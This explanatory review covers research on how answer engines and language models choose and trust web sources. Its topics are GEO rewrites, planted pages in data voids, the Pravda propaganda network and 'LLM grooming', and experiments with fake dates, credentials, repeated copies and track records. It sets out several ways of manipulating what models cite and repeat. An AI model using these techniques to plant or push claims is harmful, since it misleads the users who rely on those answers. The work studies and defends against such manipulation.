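An author could instead ask ChatGPT the customer's question and publish the reply. Druck and Smith tested something close to this, and it might attract citations if someone later asked the same model the same question. It would do little for the filter firm, though. If ChatGPT's list of good lead filters leaves the firm out, the article will too. Adding the firm's name would change the answer, and they haven't yet tested an article whose answer differs from the model's.

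If many authors did this, it would also be bad for everyone else. Druck and Smith ran 1,528 simulations in which they repeatedly fed a model its own articles, and 79.6% ended with the model giving essentially the same answer every time. In one large set of simulations, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%. The simulations added no new human writing, so answers based on the real web should stay more varied. But the detector classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for the researchers' questions in June 2026 as AI-generated.

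### Which stage each study measures

Studies of GEO have reported a gain of 41%, three successes in 54 and a loss of 6%. These results disagree mostly because the teams tested different stages and held different things fixed.

| Study | What the researchers held fixed | What they measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Five pages in the context | Share of the answer | 19.3 to 27.2 with quotations |
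| Sourirajan and colleagues | Five pages in the context | Share of the answer | About 20 to 22 with quotations, less when competitors rewrite |
| Puerto and colleagues | Up to ten pages in the context | Order of citations | 3 of 54 combinations helped |
| Vishwakarma and colleagues | Two pages in the context | Which page came first | Relevance and position dominated |
| Druck and Smith | Five to ten pages in the context | Citation rate | 38.9% for the model's own article, 7.4% for human originals |
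| *SAGEO Arena* | The page collection and the search system | Retrieval, reranking and citation | Citations fell 6% after body rewrites |
| Moore and Dunne | Nothing, but they compared pages within a site | Citation counts | Overlap with prompts mattered most |

On average, the rewrites in *SAGEO Arena* lowered the citation rate across all test pages but raised it among the pages that stayed in the context. Before rewriting, every test page was in the context, and GPT-5-mini cited 50% of them. Afterward, 84% were still in the context, and it cited 47% of all the test pages. Pages outside the context can't be cited, so it cited 0.47/0.84, or about 56%, of those that remained.

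An experimenter who had put every rewritten page straight into the context might therefore have reported a gain of about 12%, close to what Sourirajan and colleagues found for quotations. Part of that gain may come from weaker pages dropping out. Still, the experimenter would have missed the same problem as the filter firm's consultant, whose rewrite improved the last term in the citation identity but damaged the one before it.

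Martinez reaches much the same conclusion in a review. Martinez is highly confident that editing a page already in the context can change how an answer uses it, and that relevance and position are major influences, but has low confidence that any honest rewriting method lastingly makes pages easier to find on several engines. Martinez also rejects "GEO increases visibility by 40%" as a general claim, and the later studies give no reason for more optimism.

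A firm that does a quick check of its own page's citations before and after a rewrite will mostly pick up noise. In one 45-day study that Martinez describes, only about 34% to 42% of the sources an engine cited on either of two days appeared on both. The researchers suggest starting with seven or eight repetitions of each prompt. Even a reliable rise in citations wouldn't show that the page had changed what the answer says. Researchers test that by planting pages of their own.

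The visits and sales that follow a citation matter most to a shop, but there is the least evidence about them. Martinez discusses Watanabe and Nakayashiki's study of a website that optimized some of its pages. Visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold, but visits to the unchanged pages grew 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. After adjusting for that trend, the researchers estimated that the changes had multiplied visits by 1.82. Their placebo test, which looks for similar jumps at times when nothing had changed, gave a p-value of 0.16, too high to rule out chance.

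## Can a single planted page change an answer?

Researchers can test whether a page changed an answer by putting an invented claim on the page. If the claim appears nowhere else and its odd details turn up in an answer, those details almost certainly came from that page.

In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this by making up 56 harmless claims and giving each its own page. One page claimed to explain why small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red. The planted content, or at least a link to it, appeared in 31% of the answers they collected.

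### Questions that only one page answers

Guerra and colleagues placed every invention in a data void, a subject that reliable sources haven't covered. Michael Golebiewski and danah boyd described data voids in a 2019 report on search engines. When someone searches for such a subject, the engine returns whatever exists, so the first person to write about it can supply almost all the results. Golebiewski and boyd listed five ways this can happen, and Guerra's team used 10 to 12 inventions for each.

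| How the void arises | Example from the experiment | Odds of appearing, relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| News breaks before reliable reports exist | Red aircraft at the airshow | 3.57 |
| Somebody coins a term | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", places without sensors | 1.19 |
| An old term falls out of use | "Heart balm actions", a historical type of lawsuit, with a new meaning | 1.10 |
| A familiar idea gets an unfamiliar name | "Dual-proof login" for two-factor authentication | 0.74 |
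| A question assumes a conspiracy that reliable sources haven't addressed | 5G towers that push people into the countryside | 0.29 |

Only the first and last rows differ clearly from the average. Engines may favor recent pages and treat conspiracy questions cautiously, but the team didn't test either explanation.

Readers can often spot a data void in search results because all the results come from a few obscure blogs. An answer engine turns the same blogs into a confidently worded paragraph, which makes the void harder to notice.

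The team used ChatGPT to write the pages in the style of a professional publication, with invented names and figures that they could recognize later. Before publishing, they asked ChatGPT about 23 of the inventions. It denied 17 and related the other six to real concepts. Twenty-five days after publishing, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of the 56 inventions in a neutral, an excited and a skeptical tone. Of the 504 responses, 144 repeated the planted content with a link, five repeated it without one, and seven only listed the link.

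Every question contained the invented term or premise, as if the user had already heard it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a page about a fictional supplement would affect the answer to a parent who asks which supplements are safe for children, a question that many other pages answer.

### Where the page was hosted

The team put 20 pages on an established site more than six years old, 21 on new sites that they registered with Google, and the other 15 on new sites that they left for search engines to discover.

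| Type of site | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 38% | 78% | 52% | 56% |
| New, registered with Google | 43% | 14% | 30% | 29% |
| New, not registered | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the bottom row, the overall rate rises from 31% to 42.3%. The zeros probably mean that the engines' searches never found those pages. They are only weak evidence that engines distrust new sites, because new sites that Google knew about still appeared in 29% of responses. The second factor in the citation identity was zero, so nothing on the page could have helped.

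Between the top two rows, the odds of appearing are about five times higher for the established site, according to the team's statistical model. Most of that difference comes from Gemini. ChatGPT used the new sites slightly more often than the established one, so an old domain isn't an advantage everywhere. The established site also differed from the others in its links, hosting and how search engines indexed it, and the team can't separate the effects of these from the effect of age with this experiment.

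### How the page was formatted

Of the 56 pages, 46 had five features that GEO guides recommend: technical terms, an early summary, statistics, citations to outside sources, and a section on safety or limitations. The other ten had none. The features only looked like evidence, since ChatGPT had made up the statistics and no outside source could support a claim the team had just invented.

The formatted pages had slightly lower estimated odds of appearing than the unformatted ones, but the difference could easily be chance. Guerra and colleagues also report that an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect falls within chosen limits, ruled out twofold effects.

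With only ten unformatted pages, this is less conclusive than it sounds. The test compares each group with the midpoint between them, so a twofold limit on both sides leaves room for a fourfold gap between the groups. The sample is also closer to 56 pages than to 504 responses, because the nine responses about one page tend to go the same way. After the model accounts for everything the team measured, the pages still differ from each other with a variance of about 1.9 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). That variation alone gives the comparison a standard error of roughly

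√(1.9/10 + 1.9/46) ≈ 0.48

The estimated difference in log-odds is −0.20, with a rough 95% range from −1.14 to 0.74. This means the formatting could have done anything from cutting a page's odds by two-thirds to doubling them. The team's own interval is about half as wide, but it comes from an approximation that tends to understate uncertainty, and they acknowledge the choice of method can matter. An even split of 28 and 28 would have narrowed the rough range only a little.

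The same rough check puts the established site's fivefold advantage between about twofold and twelvefold. The experiment is therefore good evidence that hosting mattered and that these five features didn't have a very large effect. It can't rule out a moderate benefit. Because every page had all five features or none, it also can't show whether one feature helped while another hurt.

The experiment also can't show what formatting does when pages compete. In the rewriting studies, a page gained its share of the answer from the other pages in the context, but a page in a void has no competitors. Even the unformatted pages were polished articles, so the experiment didn't compare good presentation with bad.

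The team had chosen the five features using a side study of ChatGPT's searches on difficult research questions. They compared 894 relevant pages that ChatGPT retrieved with 4,153 that it didn't, and checked each page for 15 features. Pages with technical terms had about twice the odds of being retrieved, as did pages with statistics. But the team found no benefit when they added these features to their own pages. Perhaps the pages with statistics did well in the side study because they contained the facts ChatGPT was searching for.

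Stated provenance covered a named author or organization, an affiliation, a contact page, a date and structured metadata. It was associated with slightly lower odds of retrieval (a factor of 0.88) and citation (0.91), though the citation result could be chance. This doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT penalizes bylines, because the comparison controls for the other 14 features but not for the kind of page. A table of football results, for example, may answer a question well without naming an author. Still, the study doesn't support the advice that author details help a page get found.

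### When the answer came with a warning

Guerra and colleagues counted a planted page as a success even if the answer expressed doubt about it. Of the 149 responses that repeated planted content, 40 included some warning, such as that no other source confirmed the claim. The other 109 repeated the invented content without any warning. They made up 73.2% of the 149 and about 22% of all 504 responses.

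The user's tone had little effect on whether the content appeared. The content was in 34% of responses to excited questions, 31% to neutral ones and 28% to skeptical ones. Skepticism had a larger effect on warnings, which accompanied 41% of the repeated content when the user sounded skeptical and 16% when the question was neutral.

An engine could have justified a warning every time, because each invention had only one source. But a claim with a single source can still be true. If the filter firm publishes the only measurement of lead removal in very hard water, its page is the sole source for that figure, just as the page about red aircraft was for its claim. Including the figure with a note that only the manufacturer reports it would be fair to the firm and useful to the customer. Omitting it would leave the customer with even less information.

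### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known real case is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Researchers agree that the network exists and that chatbots sometimes cite it, but they disagree about why chatbots do so.

One explanation is "LLM grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web with text meant for language models. The American Sunlight Project investigated 108 new domains and subdomains and concluded in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) that the pro-Russia network "appears to be set up" for this purpose. A week later, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put the network's output at 3.6 million articles in 2024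 in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). As evidence of intent, they quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive turned propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI".

NewsGuard also tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It asked about each story in three styles, which it called innocent, leading and malign. According to the AI Incident Database, 34% of the 450 responses repeated the false story, 48% debunked it, and 18% gave no answer.

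In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full prompts or coding rules, used obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In April 2025 they ran their own test from two countries, with 13 prompts on four chatbots. Of the 416 responses, 5% supported a false claim, 8% cited a Pravda site, and only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

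All 34 responses that cited Pravda sites came from NewsGuard's prompts or from prompts that the team had written to match very specific Pravda stories. The remaining prompts were about false claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 responses to them cited a Pravda site. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite the network when they find little else, and that data voids explain this better than grooming does.

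Their results count against the idea that Pravda has infected chatbots' answers in general, but they are much weaker evidence about intent. The team reasoned that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across all kinds of prompts, but a flood of propaganda should also work best on subjects that nobody else covers. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes grooming as an attempt to target data voids, and Lawfare also treats grooming and data voids as compatible explanations. A void doesn't guarantee a bad citation either, since nearly all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot.

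Better evidence that Russian operators write for chatbots appeared in June 2026, though it concerns a different operation. Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), they describe plans for reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks meant to influence search engines and chatbots. At least three of the sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents don't show whether any chatbot's answers changed.

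### Why the rates range from 5% to 71%

Several teams ran new tests in 2026. NPR ran one with NewsGuard and described it in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos examined claims from a sanctioned Russian outlet. The Global Disinformation Index, which assesses the risk of disinformation on news sites, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Greene and Shapiro ran the largest test, collecting nearly 90,000 responses from five models for *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

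| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025 | 15 false stories from Pravda | 34% repeated the story |
| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 13 prompts, from widely debunked to very obscure | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran | About three-quarters debunked the story |
| Demos, in InternetUA, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | About one in six supported the claim, and 52% rebutted it |
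| GDI, October 2026 | Claims chosen because mainstream outlets hadn't covered them | 70% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 71% (Mistral Large) repeated the claim |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions drawn from propaganda and from news | Under 10% agreed with the propaganda, and fewer on ordinary questions |

The teams counted different things. GDI counts an answer as repeating a claim even if the answer attributes the claim to a source. For example, GDI asked whether Russia had taken a village called Volnoye, which it hadn't. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation, which GDI counts as repeating it. Mistral answered yes in one of its eight attempts and found no evidence for the claim in another. Of the answers counted as repeating a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true, or about 20%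 and 34% of all their answers on contested claims.

Even so, the higher rates come mostly from questions with little reliable coverage. This fits a working paper, described by NPR, in which Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Hardly anybody else has written about the Abu Dhabi inventions or the Pravda stories that chatbots repeat. A direct test of this explanation would take one false claim and vary how much competing text an engine can find, but nobody has done this yet.

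### Blocking the site or filling the void

Blocking known propaganda sites may not keep their claims out of a model's answers. GDI tested this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Blocking them cut the number of answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the propaganda claim barely changed (10 and 13 of the 34), perhaps because other sites carried the same claims. The sample is too small to be conclusive.

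The network could also reach models through training, and blocking a site later doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) counted about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab thinks these will "almost certainly" skew future models, but its own tests give less reason for confidence. An older Llama model completed an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, but couldn't reproduce text from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. DFRLab couldn't test most Pravda pages because the model was too old to have learned from them.

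Developers can also remove such text before training. Deleting near-copies, as the Olmo team did, should reduce the amount of text from a network that mostly republishes other people's articles. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network by name.

Reliable text gives a model better information about the subject, which neither kind of blocking does. Wack and other researchers found that including fact-checking articles in training data may greatly improve models' answers. For Volnoye, even a short, dated report from an independent monitor on who held the village would have given both chatbots evidence to weigh against the ministry's claim.

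## Which signs of reliability change a model's judgement?

Outside data voids, the pages a search returns often disagree, and the model has to favor some of them. It could go by who published each page, how often that publisher has been right, how recent the page is, or whether it cites anything. Researchers test which of these signs matter by changing one, keeping the rest the same, and comparing the model's answers.

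### References and tone against relevance

For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected web pages on contentious questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They gave a model one paragraph that supported yes and one that supported no, told it to use only those texts, and recorded its answer. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and showed each pair in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model sided with it.

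They then edited some of the paragraphs and compared the results with those of a harmless edit, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a neutral tone either did not change the win rate or lowered it. Adding a sentence at the top that stated which question the text was about raised it substantially, even though the sentence contained no evidence.

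Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and dates, so their experiment can't show how models use them. Although they tested models from 2023, the result for relevance seems to have lasted, since relevance also had the most influence in the tests Vishwakarma's team ran with paired product reviews in 2026.

The team also asked the models to rate how convincing each paragraph was on its own, from 1 to 5. The ratings were only weakly related to the win rates, so asking a model what it finds convincing was a poor way to predict its answers.

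### An encyclopedia against fan fiction

*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) did include web addresses. Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in the style of seven sources, from Encyclopedia Britannica and the New York Times down to fanfiction.net and an unattributed conspiratorial rant. Every test prompt included a warning to discard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the error rates when the unreliable source was fan fiction.

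| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between Britannica's figure and the story's | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Say "I don't know" when only the story has a figure | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Write a summary from both without using the story's facts | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, almost always chose Britannica over fan fiction. But when the fan fiction was the only document with an answer, o3 copied its figure almost every time, despite the instruction to abstain. This fits the results from data voids, where engines often repeated a claim that only one page made.

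Models could identify the more reliable source and still not use that judgement in their answers. While planning one summary, Gemini wrote that a fan fiction page wasn't a factual source and that caution was needed. Its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. In another test, two news articles gave different colors for Colin Powell's shirt. Gemini wrote that the Reuters article was more trustworthy than the one from an unknown source, but still answered that it didn't know the color.

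The models had two clues to each document's origin, its address and its style, and the experiment can't separate their effects. When Ahdritz and Kleiman used real news articles, which look more alike, the models made more errors.

### Who published the claim

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed the differences in style by building 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional entities such as people, companies and buildings. The tables in each pair differed only in one fact, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. They then attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private individual or social media user, and asked 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) which version was right.

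Their measure is the change in the model's answer when the sources appear:

source preference = Pr(A | tables with sources) − Pr(A | tables without sources)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives version A a probability of 0.60 when neither table has a source. The probability rises to 0.72 when A's source is a government agency and B's is a social media user. The preference for the agency is then 12 percentage points. Subtracting the 0.60 removes any preference the model had for version A itself. The team also ran every pair in both orders and averaged over all the pairs.

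All 13 models preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". Their combined ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals, including social media users, last. Within a source type, the models favored newspapers with a higher stated circulation and social media users with more followers. A person's academic title, age and gender had weak effects.

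The ranking barely changed when the models could also answer "Can't be answered". Most of them rarely chose that option, although nothing in the tables could settle the question.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of the 195 comparisons, the models stated a preference in the same direction as their behavior, but significantly stronger. In 38, they stated a significant preference in the opposite direction. Asking a model directly is therefore a fair guide to which source it will favor, but its answer tends to exaggerate the strength of that preference.

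### Repeating the claim

These preferences were easy to overturn by repeating a claim. The team compared one government agency with social media users in three ways. When the same user's table appeared twice, preferences shifted by an average of 30.0 points, and every model favored the user's claim. When two users each had a copy of the table, the shift was 33.9 points. When the two users shared a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points, and the models still favored the agency.

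Most of the effect therefore came from the second copy of the text, and very little from the second user. A sensible reader would give more weight to the second user, since copies add no evidence. An answer engine could easily retrieve such copies from three sites that had all pasted in the filter firm's press release.

Telling the models that "simple repetition" shouldn't influence them reduced the effect, but usually not by enough to restore the original ranking. The team had more success with further training of one small model, Gemma 3 4B. They kept a frozen copy of the original as a teacher and trained the new version to minimize

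0.2 × D(teacher, one copy ‖ student, one copy) + 0.8 × D(teacher, one copy ‖ student, two copies)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary answers close to the teacher's. The second trains the student to answer as if it had seen the repeated table only once.

Together with a prompt to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6, in contests between a government agency and an unattributed table. In the same contests, the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The training examples used only newspapers and private individuals, so the remedy also worked on sources outside the training data. But it preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, including any mistakes. A good remedy would also leave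 the model responsive to independent confirmation, and identical tables can't really test that.

All 13 models are older ones, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and they answered without reasoning first. Later evidence on extra documents is mixed. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested research agents, which search repeatedly and then write a long report, by giving them up to five documents that supported the same false conclusion. Across six open-source setups, the agents adopted the conclusion in an average of 54.7% of reports after one false document, 61.0% after three and 58.3% after five. With Google's Gemini Deep Research, the rate doubled from 27% after one document to 54% after three. These documents came from different invented institutions, so they looked like separate sources that agreed, whereas Schuster and colleagues used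 exact copies.

### Swapping two track records

How often a source has been right before is a better guide to its reliability than its name, which is only a rough one. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models use this record. They wrote 500 scenarios in which sources report things like an object's location or a schedule, and ran them on 13 models.

In the main test, two sources disagree. One was right in seven of its eight earlier reports, the other in four of eight. The model chooses between their claims, A and B. The researchers then swap the two records, change nothing else, and ask again in a fresh conversation. The effect of the swap is

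Pr(model chooses B | B's source has the better record) − Pr(model chooses B | A's source has the better record)

A score of 100 points means that the choice always followed the better record, and 0 means that the records made no difference.

Zhang and colleagues don't mark either choice as correct, because nothing in the scenario settles the dispute. But if past accuracy predicts future accuracy, the source with the better record is more likely to be right. With two possible answers, a report from a source that is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of (7/8)/(1/8), or 7. A report from a source that is right half the time has a ratio of 1, so the odds are 7 to 1 in favor of the first source's claim. A model that has to pick one claim should therefore change its choice whenever the two sources' records are swapped.

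The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns are in percentage points, and the sign in the final column shows only the direction.

| Model | Recognized the better record | Swapped track records | Independent evidence | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 1.0 |
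| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | −43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |

GPT-6 Sol reversed its choice every time, and Qwen3.8-27B never did. When the researchers asked separately which source had the better record, both models almost always answered correctly, so misreading the scenario can't explain Qwen3.8-27B's result. For Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers checked this by keeping only the scenarios in which it had identified the better source under both arrangements. The effect was still 0.7 points.

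The score counts only changed choices, so it doesn't show how much a model's confidence moved. If swapping the records lowered a model's confidence in A from 0.9 to 0.6, the model would still choose A and score 0. If its confidence fell from 0.51 to 0.49, it would score 100. GPT-6 Sol's result shows that the record determined its choice when everything else was equal, but a small amount of other evidence might have outweighed the record.

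The test of independent evidence compares reports based on separate observations with reports that all repeat the same one. GPT-5.4 responded strongly (70.2 points), while GPT-6 Sol hardly responded (0.7). But that design also varied track records and the quality of the evidence. In a simpler comparison, where two messengers relayed either one original observation or two, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by 42.3 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.0. So GPT-6 Sol uses independence in some settings. Other signs may have already determined its choice in the first design, though the researchers conclude only that its response depends on the setup.

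Qwen3.5-27B also handled repetition much better than the older models. Repeating a report changed its choices by only 2.0 points, and having a second messenger pass on the same observation changed them by 5.7. A second, separate observation changed them by 58.7. These differences are sensible, but the two experiments differ too much to attribute the improvement to the newer model alone. Schuster and colleagues measured probabilities on pairs of tables, while Zhang and colleagues counted choices in short stories.

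When a trusted record stated the true answer, every model in the table was right at least 96.8% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test could therefore miss these differences, because they appear only when the evidence is in dispute.

### Restating the facts and adding a rule

If a model already recognizes the better record, perhaps it needs only a prompt to use it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three Qwen models on all 500 scenarios. They added material to the prompt in stages, without adding any new evidence. The two larger models responded as follows:

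| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, arranged as a record | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The record and a rule for weighing evidence | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The numbers again measure the effect of swapping the track records. Restating the facts helped, but irrelevant text of a similar length didn't, so the improvement wasn't due to prompt length. The rule helped most, adding 39.2 points for one model and 47.2 for the other.

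Arranging the facts as a structured record made no clear difference to how the models used track records, but it made both models about 10 points more sensitive to whether two reports had separate origins.

The smaller Qwen3.5-9B ignored track records under every version of the prompt, but the rule raised its response to independent evidence from 36.2 points to 58.2. The same instruction can therefore change different habits in different models. Since the researchers tested only Qwen models, we don't know whether GPT-5.4, which also made little use of track records, would respond in the same way. (What such a rule should contain, and whether it would survive authors who know about it, are separate questions.)

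### When the page supplies its own record

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the model each source's identity or record as a fact. On the web, that information may come from the source's own page. The filter firm could write that seven of its last eight measurements agreed with independent tests, or that its newsletter has 200,000 readers. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-6 Sol treats such a claim as it treats a record in a scenario. If it does, the responsiveness that earned it a perfect score would also make it the easiest model to fool.

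A few teams have tested the effects of false dates and credentials. Fang, Tao and Chen (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, added invented publication dates to passages and had seven models rank them. Some passages moved by as many as 95 places. When two passages were equally relevant, adding dates reversed up to 25% of the models' preferences. All seven models showed the effect, though it was weaker in larger ones. They were all older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

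In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked language models 144 questions whose answers change over time, and placed the correct pages among misleading ones. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% correctly from the correct pages alone, and 64.6% when the researchers added out-of-date pages. In a harder version, they also added off-topic pages, old pages with new dates, and fabricated pages. Accuracy fell to 43.1%, and then to 34.0% when they hid the web addresses.

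They isolated the effect of the labels by swapping them between correct and misleading pages without changing the text. Swapping the dates lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the site names lowered it by 23.6. The comparison isn't exact, because the date swap used outdated pages and the site swap used deliberately false ones, some with suspicious addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". The site-name effect is larger but less worrying, because an engine has the address it fetched a page from. The filter firm can change a date in seconds, but it can't put a newspaper's address on its own page. It can, however, register a new address that looks respectable.

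Invented credentials made agents more likely to accept false conclusions in experiments by Zhu and colleagues. A model wrote 5,933 false documents, credited them to made-up institutions of high, medium or low standing, and presented them as research papers, news articles, blogs or posts. In the six open-source setups, agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the institution sounded prestigious and in 46.2% when it didn't. The format had a larger effect, with rates of 61.0% for papers and 37.5% for posts. Gemini Deep Research was especially sensitive to the institution, adopting the false conclusion in 54% of reports when its standing was high and 8% when it was low. None of the agents reached the false conclusions without the documents.

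An invented citation seems to change how a model judges a claim. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and fabricated citations to true and false statements. Journal prestige and author names had a negligible effect. Fabricated citations made all seven models less accurate on true statements, raising the error rate by 19.6 points for GPT 5.4 mini and 15.0 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On false statements, they lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's error rate by 6.5 points.

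Strange citations are more likely to have made these models doubt whatever they accompanied than to have persuaded them, because persuasion should have moved the errors in the opposite directions. The scoring may also have contributed, because the small model that did it couldn't check whether a cited work existed and may have counted some justified complaints about fake citations as errors.

The two studies can both be right. Many of the statements Khurana and colleagues used were about general knowledge or school science, which a model can check against what it learned in training. An agent researching a new subject can't check an invented institute's findings this way.

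Shopping is closer to the filter firm's situation. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested skincare recommendations from three commercial models. When all the products had the same specifications, the models always recommended the well-known brands. Authoritative marketing language, including made-up claims of clinical evidence, could overcome this advantage and had about the same effect as adding 0.17 points to a product's rating. The effect was modest and varied between models, but the firm gets it just by changing its wording, at least until competitors do the same.

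### Getting a model to check

Models are often better at spotting misleading documents when checking is a separate task. Zhu and colleagues first gave each false document in their study to five models with search tools, and kept only those that all five judged misleading. Three of the five models were then used in research agents, where they adopted many of the false documents' conclusions. The checking task involved one document and one question about it, while the research task required writing a long report.

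Agents adopted a false document's conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they received the document at the start, compared with 85.5% when it arrived just before the final write-up. Early arrival left time for other evidence to displace it. Checking the finished report claim by claim also reduced adoption, but unevenly. In one of the two open-source systems, adoption fell from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model.

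Hu and colleagues had the model judge each page for relevance and reliability before it wrote its answer, and passed on only the pages it approved. In the version with fabricated pages and visible addresses, this filtering raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy from 43.1% to 57.6% and Qwen3.8-27B's from 43.1% to 59.0%. But it lowered the accuracy of a weaker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, from 34.8% to 19.8%.

Using a sign of reliability more doesn't always improve a model's answers either. Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026), in *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, attached several kinds of metadata to retrieved facts. Dates showing when a fact was valid helped a lot with questions like who held a post in a given year. Confidence scores, added along with notes on conflicting sources, made no measurable difference on the same questions. When the researchers prompted models to use the confidence scores,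 the models used them correctly but gave worse answers, which suggests that a confidence field in a structured claim may not help.

Telling the model where a sign came from may help. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had models check answers that cited internet technical standards, including some that newer standards had replaced. The models saw the title, date and summary of both the old and the new document. In some versions they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the record's entries, so for 24 replaced standards the line wrongly listed the old document as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each model caught.

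| What the model saw about the document's status | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 23 | 17 |
| "In force" | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| "No replacement recorded" | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| "In force", as an unverified note | 18 | 24 | 17 |
| "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete | 22 | 23 | 17 |

The models gave one line more weight than two documents they could otherwise interpret quite well. Even the literally true wording, "no replacement recorded", caused most of the drop in catches. Calling the line unverified, or warning that the record had gaps, restored most of the catches, but only a few for Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open model.

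The improvement came with new errors. The researchers also included 48 older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, so the "in force" line was correct for them. GPT-5.5 wrongly called 10 of these replaced when the line came as an unverified note, and none when it saw the plain line. Shah and colleagues think the models mostly went back to judging from the texts alone instead of weighing the note against them.

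An answer engine could attach a similar warning to a date or credential it copied from a page. On this evidence, the warning would stop a false date from overriding the text, but it might also make the model ignore a true one.

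## What training does with source labels and repeated documents

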